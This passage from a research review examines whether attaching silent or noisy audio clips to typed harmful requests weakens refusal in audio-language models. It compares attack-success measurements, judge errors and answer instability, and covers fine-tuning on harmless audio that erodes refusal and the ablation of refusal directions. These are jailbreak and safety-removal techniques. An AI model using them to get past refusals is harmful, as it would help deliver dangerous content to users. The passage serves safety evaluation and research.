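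The closest thing to a later test is a technical detail in *JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which compared typed and spoken versions of 246 harmful requests in twelve models. Six of the models reportedly require audio input, so Peng, Liu and colleagues attached one second of digital silence to the typed version. The results listed under text for these six models are therefore for text with a silent clip.

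| Study | Recent models included | How the harmful request reached the model |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GPT-4o-Audio, LLaMA-Omni, Freeze-Omni, VITA-1.0, VITA-1.5 | Typed with 1 second of silence; spoken |
| Peng and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GLM-4-Voice, DiVA | Typed alone; spoken |
| Pan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Gemini 2.5 and 3 | Typed alone; spoken, with or without noise; images and video |
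| Wang and colleagues | Leading open and closed models | Typed alone; spoken, with or without background sounds |
| *AHELM* | GPT-4o Audio, Gemini 2.5, Qwen2.5-Omni | Spoken |
| Foo and Lee | Qwen2.5-Omni, Voxtral-Mini, Audio Flamingo 3 | Spoken |
| *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* | Phi-4-Multimodal | Typed alone; spoken |

SALMONN-13B, the sixth model given silence, gave harmful answers to 38.2% of the typed requests. GPT-4o-Audio did so for 0.8% (two of the 246), and the other four models for between 9.6% and 12.6%. Peng and colleagues did not run these models without the silent clip, so there is no baseline for calculating the effect of silence. Yang and colleagues did run SALMONN without audio, which suggests that whether a model requires audio may depend on the software as much as on the model.

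Even without a baseline, the results put an upper limit on the effect of silence, which cannot have raised a model's rate by more than the rate itself. One second of silence added at most 0.8 percentage points for GPT-4o-Audio and at most 9.6 for LLaMA-Omni.

These limits apply only to Peng and colleagues' conditions, which were less likely to reveal an effect than Yang and colleagues'. Peng and colleagues used a clip half as long as the shortest one in the earlier experiment. They also collected only one answer to each request and had the model choose the most likely word at every step, so a harmful answer that would appear once in 20 random attempts would probably not show up. They used a different judge, GPT-4o, and counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least 4 on a five-point scale.

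Both models gave harmful answers far more often when the same requests were spoken than when they were typed and accompanied by a second of silence. LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to 58.9% of the spoken requests, about six times its rate for typed requests with silence. For VITA-1.0, the rates were 41.5% for spoken requests and 12.6% for typed requests with silence. Much of the refusal behaviour in both models still worked when silence was added.

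## Lower refusal or less stable answers

Attaching a clip can raise the per-question rate in two ways. The model may become more willing to comply, so that more of its answers are harmful. Or its answers may vary more between attempts, so that a similar number of harmful answers is spread over more questions. Researchers can study the variation separately by asking harmless questions with a known right answer, because willingness to help with a crime doesn't affect those answers.

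### Irrelevant audio on reasoning questions

Li and colleagues tested six open models, Qwen2.5-Omni (3 billion and 7 billion parameters), Voxtral (3 billion and 24 billion), Phi-4-Multimodal and DeSTA2.5-Audio. They typed questions from GSM8K (arithmetic word problems), ARC-Challenge (science) and MMLU (a wide range of academic subjects), first with no clip and then with five seconds of silence, five seconds of Gaussian noise at -40 dBFS, or recordings of music, environmental sounds and sound effects from FSD50K. Most of the models used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely word at every step, but the Voxtral models ran at a temperature of 0.2.

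Accuracy can hide changes, because newly right answers cancel out newly wrong ones. Li and colleagues therefore also report an influence rate:

$$\text{Influence rate} = \frac{n_{ic} + n_{ci}}{N}$$

Here $n_{ic}$ is the number of answers that change from incorrect to correct when the clip is added, $n_{ci}$ is the number that change from correct to incorrect, and $N$ is the number of questions.

Qwen2.5-Omni-3B shows why the influence rate matters as well as accuracy. The model solved 79.15% of the GSM8K problems both with no clip and with silence, yet the influence rate was 10.16%. The standard GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so silence changed 134 answers, 67 from right to wrong and 67 from wrong to right.

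Some of those changes might have happened without the silence. Greedy decoding should give the same answer every time, but small rounding differences in the hardware can change which word the model picks. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, ran text models on 876 harmful prompts five times each with greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B gave identical answers across runs on 73.4% of the prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so on 17.6%.

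Li and colleagues do not report a second run without audio, which would have directly measured how many answers change from rounding alone. However, 5.7% of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's GSM8K answers changed between the silence and noise conditions. Those two runs differed in their clips as well as in any rounding, so rounding alone probably accounts for no more than 5.7%, and the clip for a good part of the 10.16%. The answers given with silence were also more similar to those given with noise than to those given without audio, which suggests that for this model the presence of a clip mattered more than its content. SALMONN, by contrast, reacted to noise much more than to silence.

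Accuracy usually fell slightly across the six models, and the largest drops were on MMLU. Within the Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral families, the larger model was less sensitive to the audio. On both GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, accuracy dropped and the influence rate rose as silence or noise lengthened from 1 to 30 seconds, and as noise got louder, from -60 to -20 dBFS.

For Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and Phi-4-Multimodal, the influence rate on GSM8K rose steeply with temperature, but random sampling would cause some of that increase even without audio. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, two independent attempts differ in correctness with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 32% when $p$ is 0.8. The accuracy results are better evidence of the audio's effect, because repeating a question does not change average accuracy. As temperature rose, accuracy fell more steeply with audio attached than without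 it.

### Prompting and majority voting

Li and colleagues tried two simple remedies. The first was an instruction before each question to focus on whichever text or audio contained useful information. Its effect was inconsistent. With silence attached, the instruction cut Phi-4-Multimodal's influence rate on ARC-Challenge from 15.70% to 11.01%, but raised it on GSM8K from 12.96% to 14.40%. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's rate on GSM8K changed little, from 10.16% to 10.54%.

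The second remedy was to generate eight answers instead of one, at a temperature of 0.5, and take the most common. This reduced Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's influence rate on GSM8K to 4.32% and raised its accuracy with silence to 85.29%.

Voting over eight answers also helps separate random variation from a real loss of ability, because random errors tend to cancel out, while a clip that makes the right answer less likely should still lower accuracy. The table gives the number of answers that silence changed in each direction, calculated from the reported rates and the sizes of the standard test sets (1,319 questions in GSM8K and 1,172 in ARC-Challenge).

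| Model and benchmark | One answer: right to wrong | One answer: wrong to right | Vote of eight: right to wrong | Vote of eight: wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, GSM8K | 67 | 67 | 30 | 27 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ARC-Challenge | 54 | 52 | 40 | 25 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, GSM8K | 92 | 79 | 51 | 33 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, ARC-Challenge | 107 | 77 | 87 | 39 |

Voting cut the total number of changes from 595 to 332, so much of the effect was instability. But the remaining changes were more one-sided. Silence reduced the two models' correct answers by a net 45 without voting and by 84 with it. Silence therefore seems to make answers less stable and also make some right answers less likely, at least in Phi-4-Multimodal.

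### How instability affects the per-question rate

The same distinction applies to refusals. Suppose that question $i$ draws a harmful answer with probability $p_i$ on each attempt. As Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p_i)^k$, and the rate for a whole test is the average of this over its questions. For five attempts at each of $n$ questions,

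$$\text{ASR-q} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^5\right]$$

Without a clip, 7.47% of Qwen-Audio's answers were harmful. If every question had carried that same risk, the per-question rate would have been

$$1-(1-0.0747)^5 \approx 32.2\%$$

Qwen-Audio's harmful answers clustered on certain questions, as Qwen2-Audio's did, which kept the per-question rate that Yang and colleagues observed down to 19.71%. If a clip spread the same risk evenly over all the questions, that rate would rise by about 12 percentage points without the model giving more harmful answers.

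Such spreading does happen in text models when the temperature changes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sent 100 harmful prompts to Meta's Llama 2 chat models, trying each prompt 49 times at each of 49 sampling settings. About 20% of answers were harmful at nearly every setting except the highest temperatures. But the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose with temperature. Many prompts became less likely to get a harmful answer, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which is often enough to produce at least one harmful answer in 49 attempts.

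The next table shows the equal-risk calculation for the text-only results of all four models in the silence and noise experiment. The last column shows how far the per-question rate could rise without increasing the average share of harmful answers.

| Model | Per-attempt rate | Per-question rate, observed | Per-question rate at equal risk | Possible rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.47% | 19.71% | 32.2% | 12.5 |
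| Qwen2-Audio | 6.59% | 20.95% | 28.9% | 7.9 |
| SALMONN-7B | 24.00% | 32.76% | 74.6% | 41.9 |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.86% | 45.43% | 91.5% | 46.0 |

Qwen-Audio's largest change, a rise of 32.58 points to 52.29%, is too big to come from spreading alone. A rate of 52.29% implies a per-attempt rate of at least 10.46%, and the equal-risk formula raises that minimum to 13.8%. The true figure was probably higher, since harmful answers tend to cluster. For comparison, the typed instruction that brought Qwen-Audio's per-question rate to 44.00% gave a per-attempt rate of 19.49%.

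If the 32.58% had been a relative increase, the new per-question rate would have been about 26%, which the model could have reached without complying more often. For the SALMONN models, spreading the same number of harmful answers over more questions could raise the per-question rate by a very large amount, so their high rates with noise do not show that they gave more harmful answers on average.

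### Random changes can also increase compliance

A higher average rate of harmful answers also doesn't show whether the audio specifically lowers refusal or just makes answers less stable. When a model refuses nearly every request, random changes to its answers will turn far more refusals into harmful answers than the reverse, because there are more refusals to change.

Less stable answers alone could produce about as large an increase in the number of questions that draw a harmful answer as the one measured on Qwen-Audio. In an average run without a clip, 69 of the 350 questions drew at least one harmful answer in five attempts, and 281 drew none. Suppose a clip gave every answer, safe or harmful, a 10% chance of switching to the other kind. Then $1-0.9^5$, or 41%, of the 281 questions would draw at least one harmful answer, adding about 115 to the 69. A few of the 69 would lose their only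 harmful answer, so the total would be roughly 180. The actual total with the most effective clip was 183. The assumed switching would also raise the per-attempt rate from 7.47% to about 16%, even though the clip had no particular tendency to weaken refusal.

The example does not show that this is what happened. Its 10% figure is close to the influence rates Li and colleagues measured, but those came from newer models answering harmless questions, mostly with greedy decoding. Replacing a refusal with usable instructions is also a bigger change than giving a different answer to a sum.

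Still, refusals vary considerably even with no clip attached. At a temperature of 1.0, the setting that Yang and colleagues used, Larsen found that between 12.6% and 23.6% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, received different labels (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) across five runs. The cause of a harmful answer makes little difference to a user's safety, but a model whose refusals have become erratic may need a different fix from one that has become more willing to comply.

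### Judge errors and off-topic answers

Changes in the reported rate can also come from the automated judge. Chouldechova and colleagues express the expected per-attempt rate as

$$\text{ASR-a} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true share of harmful answers, TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. If both error rates stay the same when a clip is added, the judge can distort the size of a change but cannot create one. If the clip makes answers stranger and the judge flags more of them by mistake, the rate rises although the true share of harmful answers has not.

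The per-question rate magnifies a judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers has a 9.6% chance of flagging at least one of five harmless answers, assuming its errors are independent. At 5%, the chance is 22.6%.

Judges make more errors on some kinds of answers than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge, used in earlier work, that flagged replies containing only an end-of-text marker. Larsen's judge, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes gave different labels to identical answers. Among prompts to which a model gave the same answer five times, the judge's labels differed for 1 of 643 prompts with Llama and 9 of 154 with Qwen 2.5.

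Errors of this kind are unlikely to explain all of Qwen-Audio's largest rise. To do so, the judge would have had to wrongly flag about 10% more of the harmless answers, and plain refusals are easy to recognise. Human labels for a sample of the answers given with noise would show how much of the rise came from judge errors.

Off-topic answers have the opposite effect, because the judge counts them as safe. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 typed requests and answers 10 harmfully. With noise, it refuses 60, answers 12 harmfully and gives 28 irrelevant replies. The attack success rate rises by only 2 points, although the model refuses a third fewer requests. Larsen suspects something similar at high temperature. The share of fully compliant answers was lowest at 1.0, the highest temperature tested, perhaps because the answers were less coherent.

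Pan and colleagues deal with this by checking whether the model understood each input. They ask it a separate, harmless question about what it perceives, then calculate harmful-answer and refusal rates only for the inputs it described correctly. Five language models vote on each label, and people review three-to-two splits. In a test of silent clips, the equivalent check would ask the model to restate the typed request with the clip still attached. If the model failed to do so in the 28 off-topic cases in the example, the harmful-answer rate for the rest would be 12 out of 72, or 16.7%.

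### Controls for a decisive experiment

Research on images provides a useful design. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, tested ten vision-language models on every combination of eight image conditions and three types of typed request. The image conditions include no image, a blank image and random noise, and one type of request is harmless. An audio version could use the same structure with the following controls:

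- Per-attempt rates for refusals, harmful answers and off-topic answers, reported separately. These would show whether harmful answers had become more common or only more widely spread.
- Greedy decoding as well as sampling. Greedy decoding removes deliberate randomness but can miss occasional harmful answers. Running the text-only condition twice would show how many answers change when nothing has been added.
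- Paired questions, with changes counted in each direction. Yang and colleagues already asked the same questions with and without clips, but they published totals, which do not show how many individual questions moved each way.
- Harmless typed requests with the same clips. If answers are merely less stable, the model should start refusing some of these as well.
- Neutral text of the same length as the clip and in the same position. For a five-second clip in Qwen2-Audio, that means about 125 tokens. If the text changes refusals as much as the clip does, the cause is probably the longer input and not the audio.

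Results also depend on the number of attempts. In Larsen's tests of Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, the label of a single answer matched the majority label from five attempts 90.3% of the time, and the majority label from three answers matched it 94.8% of the time.

The possible explanations predict different combinations of results:

| Measurement | More willing to comply | Less stable answers | More off-topic answers |
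|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Harmful answers per attempt | Rise | Rise, if the model usually refuses | Stay the same or fall |
| Refusals of harmless requests | Stay the same or fall | Rise | Stay the same or fall |
| Changes on paired harmful questions | Mostly from refusal to compliance | Similar shares of refusals and harmful answers switch | Refusals and harmful answers both become irrelevant |

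Foo and Lee's refusal margin could supplement these counts, and it needs no sampling. They take the scores a model gives to possible first words of its answer, combine those for refusal openers such as "Sorry", and subtract the combined score for compliance openers such as "Sure". A clip that makes the model more willing to comply should lower the margin on most harmful questions, whereas one that only makes its answers less stable should raise it on some and lower it on others.

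However, the margin cannot replace the written answers. When Foo and Lee lowered the margin by similar amounts in several models, 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals became harmful answers, but none of DeSTA2.5-Audio's did.

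## Safety lost in audio training and safety lost to the clip

Two things can make an audio-language model answer a harmful request that its backbone would refuse. Audio training may have changed the backbone's weights so that the model refuses less often even without a clip. Or the clip may make the model less likely to refuse by changing its input, while the weights stay the same.

Let $r(w, x)$ be the rate of harmful answers for weights $w$ and input $x$. With $w_0$ for the original backbone, $w_1$ for the model after audio training, $t$ for the typed request and $a$ for the clip, the total change is

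$$r(w_1, t{+}a) - r(w_0, t) = \big[r(w_1, t) - r(w_0, t)\big] + \big[r(w_1, t{+}a) - r(w_1, t)\big]$$

The first bracket is the loss from training, and the second is the effect of the clip. The two are not fully independent, because the clip's effect may depend on how audio training changed the weights. The original backbone accepts only text, so it can't be given the clip to check this.

### Typed questions without audio

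To measure the first bracket, Yang and colleagues sent their 350 typed questions, without audio, to each audio-language model and to the text model they name as its backbone. The last column, calculated from the two rates, gives the average number of harmful answers in five attempts for questions that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Per-attempt rate | Per-question rate | Harmful answers per affected question |
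|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B-Chat (backbone) | 2.17% | 8.10% | 1.3 |
| Qwen-Audio | 7.47% | 19.71% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.59% | 20.95% | 1.6 |
| Vicuna-7B (backbone) | 39.96% | 68.19% | 2.9 |
| SALMONN-7B | 24.00% | 32.76% | 3.7 |
| Vicuna-13B (backbone) | 21.26% | 48.76% | 2.2 |
| SALMONN-13B | 38.86% | 45.43% | 4.3 |

In an average run, Qwen-7B-Chat gave at least one harmful answer to 28 of the questions, Qwen-Audio to 69 and Qwen2-Audio to 73. The rate of harmful answers per attempt roughly tripled in both audio models, so they gave more harmful answers overall, not just the same number spread over more questions. Yang and colleagues conclude that multimodal training weakened the backbone's safety.

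For Qwen-Audio, the safety losses from audio training and from the clip are both known. Without a clip, its per-question rate was 11.61 points higher than its backbone's, and the most effective clip added another 32.58 points.

The gap between the models and their backbone also depends on how the request is worded. When Yang and colleagues put the typed questions inside an instruction asking for detailed steps, the gap grew to 22.19 points for Qwen-Audio but shrank to 6.67 for Qwen2-Audio. *Audio Jailbreak* (2025) found that Qwen2-Audio and several other models were similarly safe on text and audio inputs, and concluded that adding audio does not compromise the backbone's safety.

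### Is Qwen-7B-Chat the right comparison?

These differences measure a loss only if the audio models started from Qwen-7B-Chat, which Chu and colleagues' report leaves uncertain for Qwen2-Audio.

If Qwen2-Audio started from the version of Qwen-7B without chat and safety training, audio training could not have removed the chat model's refusals, because Qwen2-Audio never had them. It would have learned to refuse during its own later training, and the 12.85-point difference would be between two models trained separately from the same base model. Qwen2-Audio would still be less safe than Qwen-7B-Chat on typed requests, but the cause might be weaker safety training rather than audio. This uncertainty does not affect the measured effect of a clip, which comes from comparing Qwen2-Audio with and without the clip.

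### Why SALMONN cannot show the same loss

SALMONN-7B inherited fairly weak safety behaviour from its backbone, Vicuna-7B, which already gave harmful answers on 40% of attempts. SALMONN-7B's rate is lower because many of its answers are irrelevant, not because audio training made it safer.

The result for the 13-billion-parameter version, SALMONN-13B, is harder to explain. It gave harmful answers to slightly fewer questions than its backbone, Vicuna-13B, but its per-attempt rate was 17.6 points higher. When it answered a question harmfully, it did so on an average of 4.3 of five attempts, compared with 2.2 for Vicuna-13B. Irrelevant answers would lower the per-attempt rate too, so they cannot explain the increase. SALMONN-13B may have lost some refusals, or its answers may vary less between attempts.

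Audio training weakened SALMONN's ability to follow instructions in general. *DeSTA2.5-Audio* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether models follow instructions about the form of an answer, such as a word limit. SALMONN followed 36.89% of them, about half the rate of its text backbone. The backbone's behaviour changed even though its own weights stayed fixed, because SALMONN's add-on weights alter what the backbone computes.

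### Training on harmless audio

Comparing one model before and after further training avoids the uncertainty about backbones. Roh and colleagues did this with Audio Flamingo 3, Kimi-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni. They trained each model on harmless spoken questions and answers, mostly from a set of 6,083 factual questions recorded by speakers with 11 regional English accents. They left the audio encoder unchanged and trained only add-on weights in the backbone, so any loss of refusal had to come from the backbone.

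They then played the models 520 harmful requests read by a synthetic voice. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer before training, after training on a random quarter of the questions, and after training on the quarter that each model's encoder placed closest to harmful requests.

| Model | Before | Random quarter | Closest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.62% | 5.38% | 58.08% |
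| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.69% | 13.85% | 14.81% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.19% | 5.19% | 30.09% |

The closest questions were about harmless subjects. For example, the encoder placed one about when the polio vaccine was developed near a request for instructions on hacking a corporate network. Selecting questions by how similar their transcripts were to harmful requests raised Kimi-Audio's rate even more, to 87.12%.

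Random selection gave less predictable results. Roh and colleagues also trained models on random halves and three-quarters of the data, and the rate rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and sample size. In the ninth, Kimi-Audio trained on a random half, the rate fell to 2.88%.

On a spoken reasoning test, a version of Kimi-Audio that answered 65.58% of the harmful requests lost 5.3 points of accuracy, while a version of Qwen2.5-Omni that answered about 30% of them gained 0.7 points, so the models had not simply broken down.

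To test whether the audio itself was responsible, Roh and colleagues trained two of the models on transcripts of the selected questions. With a quarter of the data, audio training raised Audio Flamingo 3's rate to 20.19%, while text training lowered it to 2.12%. Both kinds of training raised Qwen2.5-Omni's rate, to 9.42% with audio and 16.35% with text. Some of Qwen2.5-Omni's loss of safety may therefore come from further training in general, which can also weaken refusal in text models.

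Roh and colleagues also examined how training changed the backbone's internal states. They averaged these states over requests the model had refused and over those it had answered, and took the difference as a refusal direction. In Audio Flamingo 3, the average value along this direction in a late layer fell from about 186 to 34 after training on a quarter of the audio, and to 8 after training on three-quarters. They interpret this as a sign that the model still recognises harmful content but no longer refuses it. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-Omni, because the original model had answered only one of the 520 requests, so the average for answered requests came from a single example.

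The study shows that training on harmless audio can weaken refusal through the backbone alone. But all its harmful requests were spoken, so it does not measure how much the training weakened refusal of typed requests, with or without a clip.

### Could audio tokens become a cue to comply?

Audio training might also explain why a clip has an effect. This training repeatedly pairs audio tokens with helpful answers. If it includes almost no examples of refusals after audio, the model may learn to associate audio with answering. Even a silent clip could then make the model more likely to comply with a harmful typed request. This can be called the association hypothesis.

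Roh and colleagues make a related argument about harmful speech. They argue that training on harmless audio rewards helpful answers in a region of the model's internal space where its inherited refusals are weak.

*RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the documentation of 38 models that accept speech and found safety alignment through data filtering, training or guardrails reported for only seven, four of them open. Some developers may have done such work without documenting it, and the seven models may not all have been trained to refuse when audio is present.

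Savoldi and colleagues also tested the hypothesis more directly, in newer models. They sent typed harmful requests and questions built on stereotypes, in five languages, with and without six seconds of silence, background noise or babble. Four of the five open models gave more harmful or controversial answers with each kind of clip than with text alone, by up to 20 points for Voxtral. Qwen3-Omni did so with only one kind. Merely adding audio therefore seems to affect several models, as the hypothesis predicts, but this could also be because the clip is an unfamiliar input or makes answers less stable.

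One of the four, Phi-4-Multimodal, did have safety training with audio. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes how Microsoft converted its text safety data to speech. This data was "voice-only", so it would teach the model to refuse harmful speech but not necessarily a harmful typed request with an irrelevant clip. Phi-4-Multimodal's results therefore count against the idea that the problem arises only when audio training contains no refusals. They fit a narrower explanation, that the model needs training on refusals of typed requests paired with audio.

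A result from Qwen2-Audio also suggests that the combination of audio and typed text matters. When Yang and colleagues gave the model the harmful questions as speech with no typed text, 25.43% drew at least one harmful answer in five attempts, not much more than when the questions were typed. Adding a typed instruction to the speech more than doubled that figure, but the same kind of instruction made much less difference without audio. A clip with typed text resembles Qwen2-Audio's audio-analysis tasks, in which a user asks about a recording, so this format might prompt the model to answer. But the instruction also asks directly for detailed steps, and its effect may be stronger with speech for some other reason.

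The presence of audio alone does not explain other results. Noise affected SALMONN much more than silence did, although both put audio tokens in the input. In Roh and colleagues' study, the effect of harmless audio depended heavily on its content. Training Kimi-Audio on one set of questions raised its rate from 4.62% to 87.12%, but training it on the same questions with added café noise lowered the rate to 0.96%. Training Audio Flamingo 3 on the quarter of questions least similar to harmful requests lowered its rate from 7.69% to 3.27%. In both cases, the training still paired audio with helpful answers.

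The hypothesis is still a conjecture. To test it, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same audio data and the same harmful typed requests, with refusals as the correct answers. Only one copy would see the requests with irrelevant clips attached, but both would get equal practice in refusing. If the association causes the effect, a silent clip should weaken refusal less in the copy that saw refusals with clips. No one appears to have published such an experiment.

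### Models with a frozen backbone

DeSTA2.5-Audio offers another way to separate the causes, because audio training left its language model unchanged. Lu and colleagues built it from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a safety-trained text model from Meta, and Whisper-large-v3. They froze both and trained only the adapter between them, which contains 131 million of the model's 8.8 billion parameters.

Given only text, DeSTA2.5-Audio is therefore the same as the original Llama model if the system prompt and chat template match, so the first bracket in the equation is zero. If a silent clip changes how often DeSTA2.5-Audio refuses typed requests, the backbone cannot have learned that response during audio training. The cause must be the new input, which includes the audio tokens and any text the template adds around them.

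The adapter also turns each clip into 64 vectors, regardless of how many the encoder produces. Unlike in Qwen2-Audio, a longer silence therefore does not by itself take up more of the input.

Freezing the backbone does not completely rule out the association hypothesis, because the adapter could still learn to produce audio tokens that make the backbone more likely to comply. Lu and colleagues reduced the risk of distorting the backbone's behaviour by having Llama itself write the training answers from text descriptions of about 7,000 hours of audio. Any refusals it wrote would also have become training examples, unless Lu and colleagues filtered them out.

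An adapter can disrupt a frozen backbone. In one variant, Lu and colleagues trained the adapter on answers written by another model, Qwen2.5, and after the fourth pass through the data the system produced repetitive or nonsensical text. The backbone's weights had not changed, so the audio tokens must have caused the breakdown.

If adding a silent clip changed DeSTA2.5-Audio's refusals, that would show that the effect does not require changes to the backbone. The adapter could have learned a cue, or the clip's tokens could just be unfamiliar. If refusals did not change, that would suggest that changes to the backbone matter in other models, although those models differ from DeSTA2.5-Audio in many other ways.

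No published test appears to have measured how DeSTA2.5-Audio responds to harmful typed requests paired with a meaningless clip. The closest result comes from Lu and colleagues, who tested it with spoken harmful requests. When DeSTA2.5-Audio detects speech, it gives its Llama backbone a Whisper transcript along with the 64 audio vectors. They compared it with a system that gave the same Llama model only a Whisper transcript. This is almost a comparison of text with and without audio vectors, except that the vectors represent the spoken request instead of silence.

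DeSTA2.5-Audio scored 98.27 for safety and the transcript-only system scored 98.08, a difference of one request if the test used the full set of 520. The audio tokens did not noticeably weaken refusal, but this test may be too easy to reveal a moderate effect. Qwen2-Audio scored 96.73 on it, yet 28.11% of its answers to Yang and colleagues' spoken questions were harmful. In Foo and Lee's tests, DeSTA2.5-Audio refused only 87% of spoken harmful requests, so those tests could show a difference more easily.

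## How the clip shifts internal states and whether the shift reaches refusal

A silent clip does not change the typed request or the model's weights, so it can change the answer only through the vectors that the backbone computes from its input. Each layer of the backbone produces a new vector, called a hidden state, for every token in the prompt. In Qwen2-Audio, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers. The hidden state at the last position of the prompt matters most for refusal, because after the final layer it determines the probabilities for the first word of the answer.

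Yang and colleagues explain their results by proposing that a meaningless clip moves a request's hidden states far from those of the same text on its own, to a region where the model's safety behaviour is "relatively unpredictable". Under this shift hypothesis, the clip moves hidden states out of the region where text safety training took effect.

For a given layer and position, the representation shift is

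$$d = h(t, a) - h(t)$$

where $h(t)$ is the hidden state for the typed request alone and $h(t, a)$ is the state for the same request with the clip. The subtraction works only at positions that both prompts contain, which are the tokens of the question and the template tokens around it. The audio positions have no counterpart in the text-only prompt. If the clip comes after the question, $d$ is zero at every token of the question.

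To support the hypothesis, the shift must make refusal less likely. A nonzero $d$ alone is not enough, because adding almost anything to a prompt, even a polite greeting, changes its hidden states.

### Plots of the hidden states

Yang and colleagues' evidence for the shift comes from t-SNE, a method that plots long vectors in two dimensions so that close neighbours stay close. They plotted harmful and harmless questions without audio, and the harmful questions again with silence or noise, using the clip lengths that had produced the highest and lowest per-question rates.

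In both Qwen models, silence and noise of every length made the plotted points jump to new clusters. Noise did the same in SALMONN. Silence moved SALMONN's points gradually in one direction as the clip grew longer, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers rose only slightly. The main argument for the hypothesis is that the plots match the rates.

However, each point in these plots is an average of the final layer's hidden states over the whole query. Unless Yang and colleagues removed the audio positions first, the average is

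$$\bar{h} = \frac{n_a \bar{h}_a + n_t \bar{h}_t}{n_a + n_t}$$

for $n_a$ audio tokens with mean state $\bar{h}_a$ and $n_t$ text tokens with mean state $\bar{h}_t$. A ten-second clip gives Qwen2-Audio 250 audio tokens. With 20 text tokens, audio makes up 93% of the average. The point would therefore jump even if the clip left every text position exactly where it was and the model refused as often as before.

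The same arithmetic may explain why silence looked different in SALMONN, which uses far fewer tokens per second. With 20 text tokens, audio makes up 71% of the tokens in Qwen2-Audio for a 2-second clip and 95% for a 14-second clip. In SALMONN, by the estimates given earlier, the share rises from about 23% to 67%. If silent tokens have similar hidden states at every length, SALMONN's average should move steadily away from the text as the clip grows, as the plot shows. Token counts cannot explain everything, because noise made SALMONN's points jump with the same number of tokens.

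Averaging also seems to hide the distinction that refusal depends on. When Yang and colleagues plotted only Qwen2-Audio's state at the last position, a clear boundary separated typed harmful questions from harmless ones. In the averaged plot, the two kinds of question are mixed together. The prompts differed somewhat, since those in the last-position plot included an instruction. But Yang and colleagues describe the last state as reflecting the model's likely response and the average as reflecting its overall understanding of the query.

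Distances in a t-SNE plot do not measure safety either. The method preserves neighbourhoods, so the width of a gap between two clusters has no fixed meaning, and no direction on the page corresponds to refusal. The Qwen points also jumped for the clip lengths that least affected harmful answers, so a jump alone does not predict a loss of refusal.

*The Alignment Curse* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares typed and spoken versions of the same prompts. It proves that if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their hidden states (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) is at most $\delta$, the probability of any given kind of answer differs by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$. The inequality behind this holds for any two distributions, so it also covers typed requests with and without silence. A divergence of 0.02 would limit the change in the refusal rate to 10 percentage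 points. Above 2, the limit exceeds 100 points, so the theorem no longer constrains the change. The clusters in the Qwen plots are far enough apart to suggest a large divergence, in which case the theorem doesn't establish whether refusal survives.

Evidence from harmless questions also suggests that the size of a disturbance does not predict its effect well. Sun, Xu and Dou (2026), in *Selective Listening*, attached irrelevant environmental sounds to reasoning questions and measured activity late in Qwen2.5-Omni's audio pathway. The activity was about equally strong whether the sound turned a right answer wrong or left the answer unchanged. However, the model's margin for the right answer before any sound was attached differed sharply between the two groups. A sound of ordinary strength presumably changes the answers that were already close.

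### Where the refusal margin depends on the backbone

Foo and Lee connect hidden states to refusal in a better way, because they changed the states and measured what happened. They took 588 harmful requests in 14 categories from three public test sets and paired each with a harmless prompt on the same subject, such as one about how incident responders contain malware. A synthetic voice read all the prompts aloud.

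Their outcome measure is the refusal margin described earlier. In full, it is

$$G(x) = \log \sum_{k \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_k(x)} - \log \sum_{k \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_k(x)}$$

where $z_k(x)$ is the model's score for token $k$ as the first token of its answer to prompt $x$. The set $\mathcal{R}$ contains the refusal openers and $\mathcal{C}$ the compliance openers. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio between the total probabilities of the two sets. At zero they are equally likely. Qwen2.5-Omni's average margin on harmful requests was 6.85, which corresponds to refusal openers being about 940 times as likely.

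To find the refusal direction at each layer, Foo and Lee averaged the last-position states for harmful prompts ($\mu_H$) and for harmless ones ($\mu_B$), and scaled the difference to length 1:

$$r = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}$$

They then removed this direction from the hidden states at one layer, replacing each state $h$ with $h - (r \cdot h)\,r$ and rescaling the result to the original length of $h$. The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024), which studied text models. Foo and Lee fitted the direction on ten categories of harm and tested it on 238 pairs from the other four, so the results do not depend on fitting and testing on the same topics.

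| What they removed in Qwen2.5-Omni | Change in refusal margin |
|---|---|
| One direction at the projector | -0.013 |
| Sixteen directions at the projector | -0.14 |
| Direction at layer 8 of the backbone | -0.10 |
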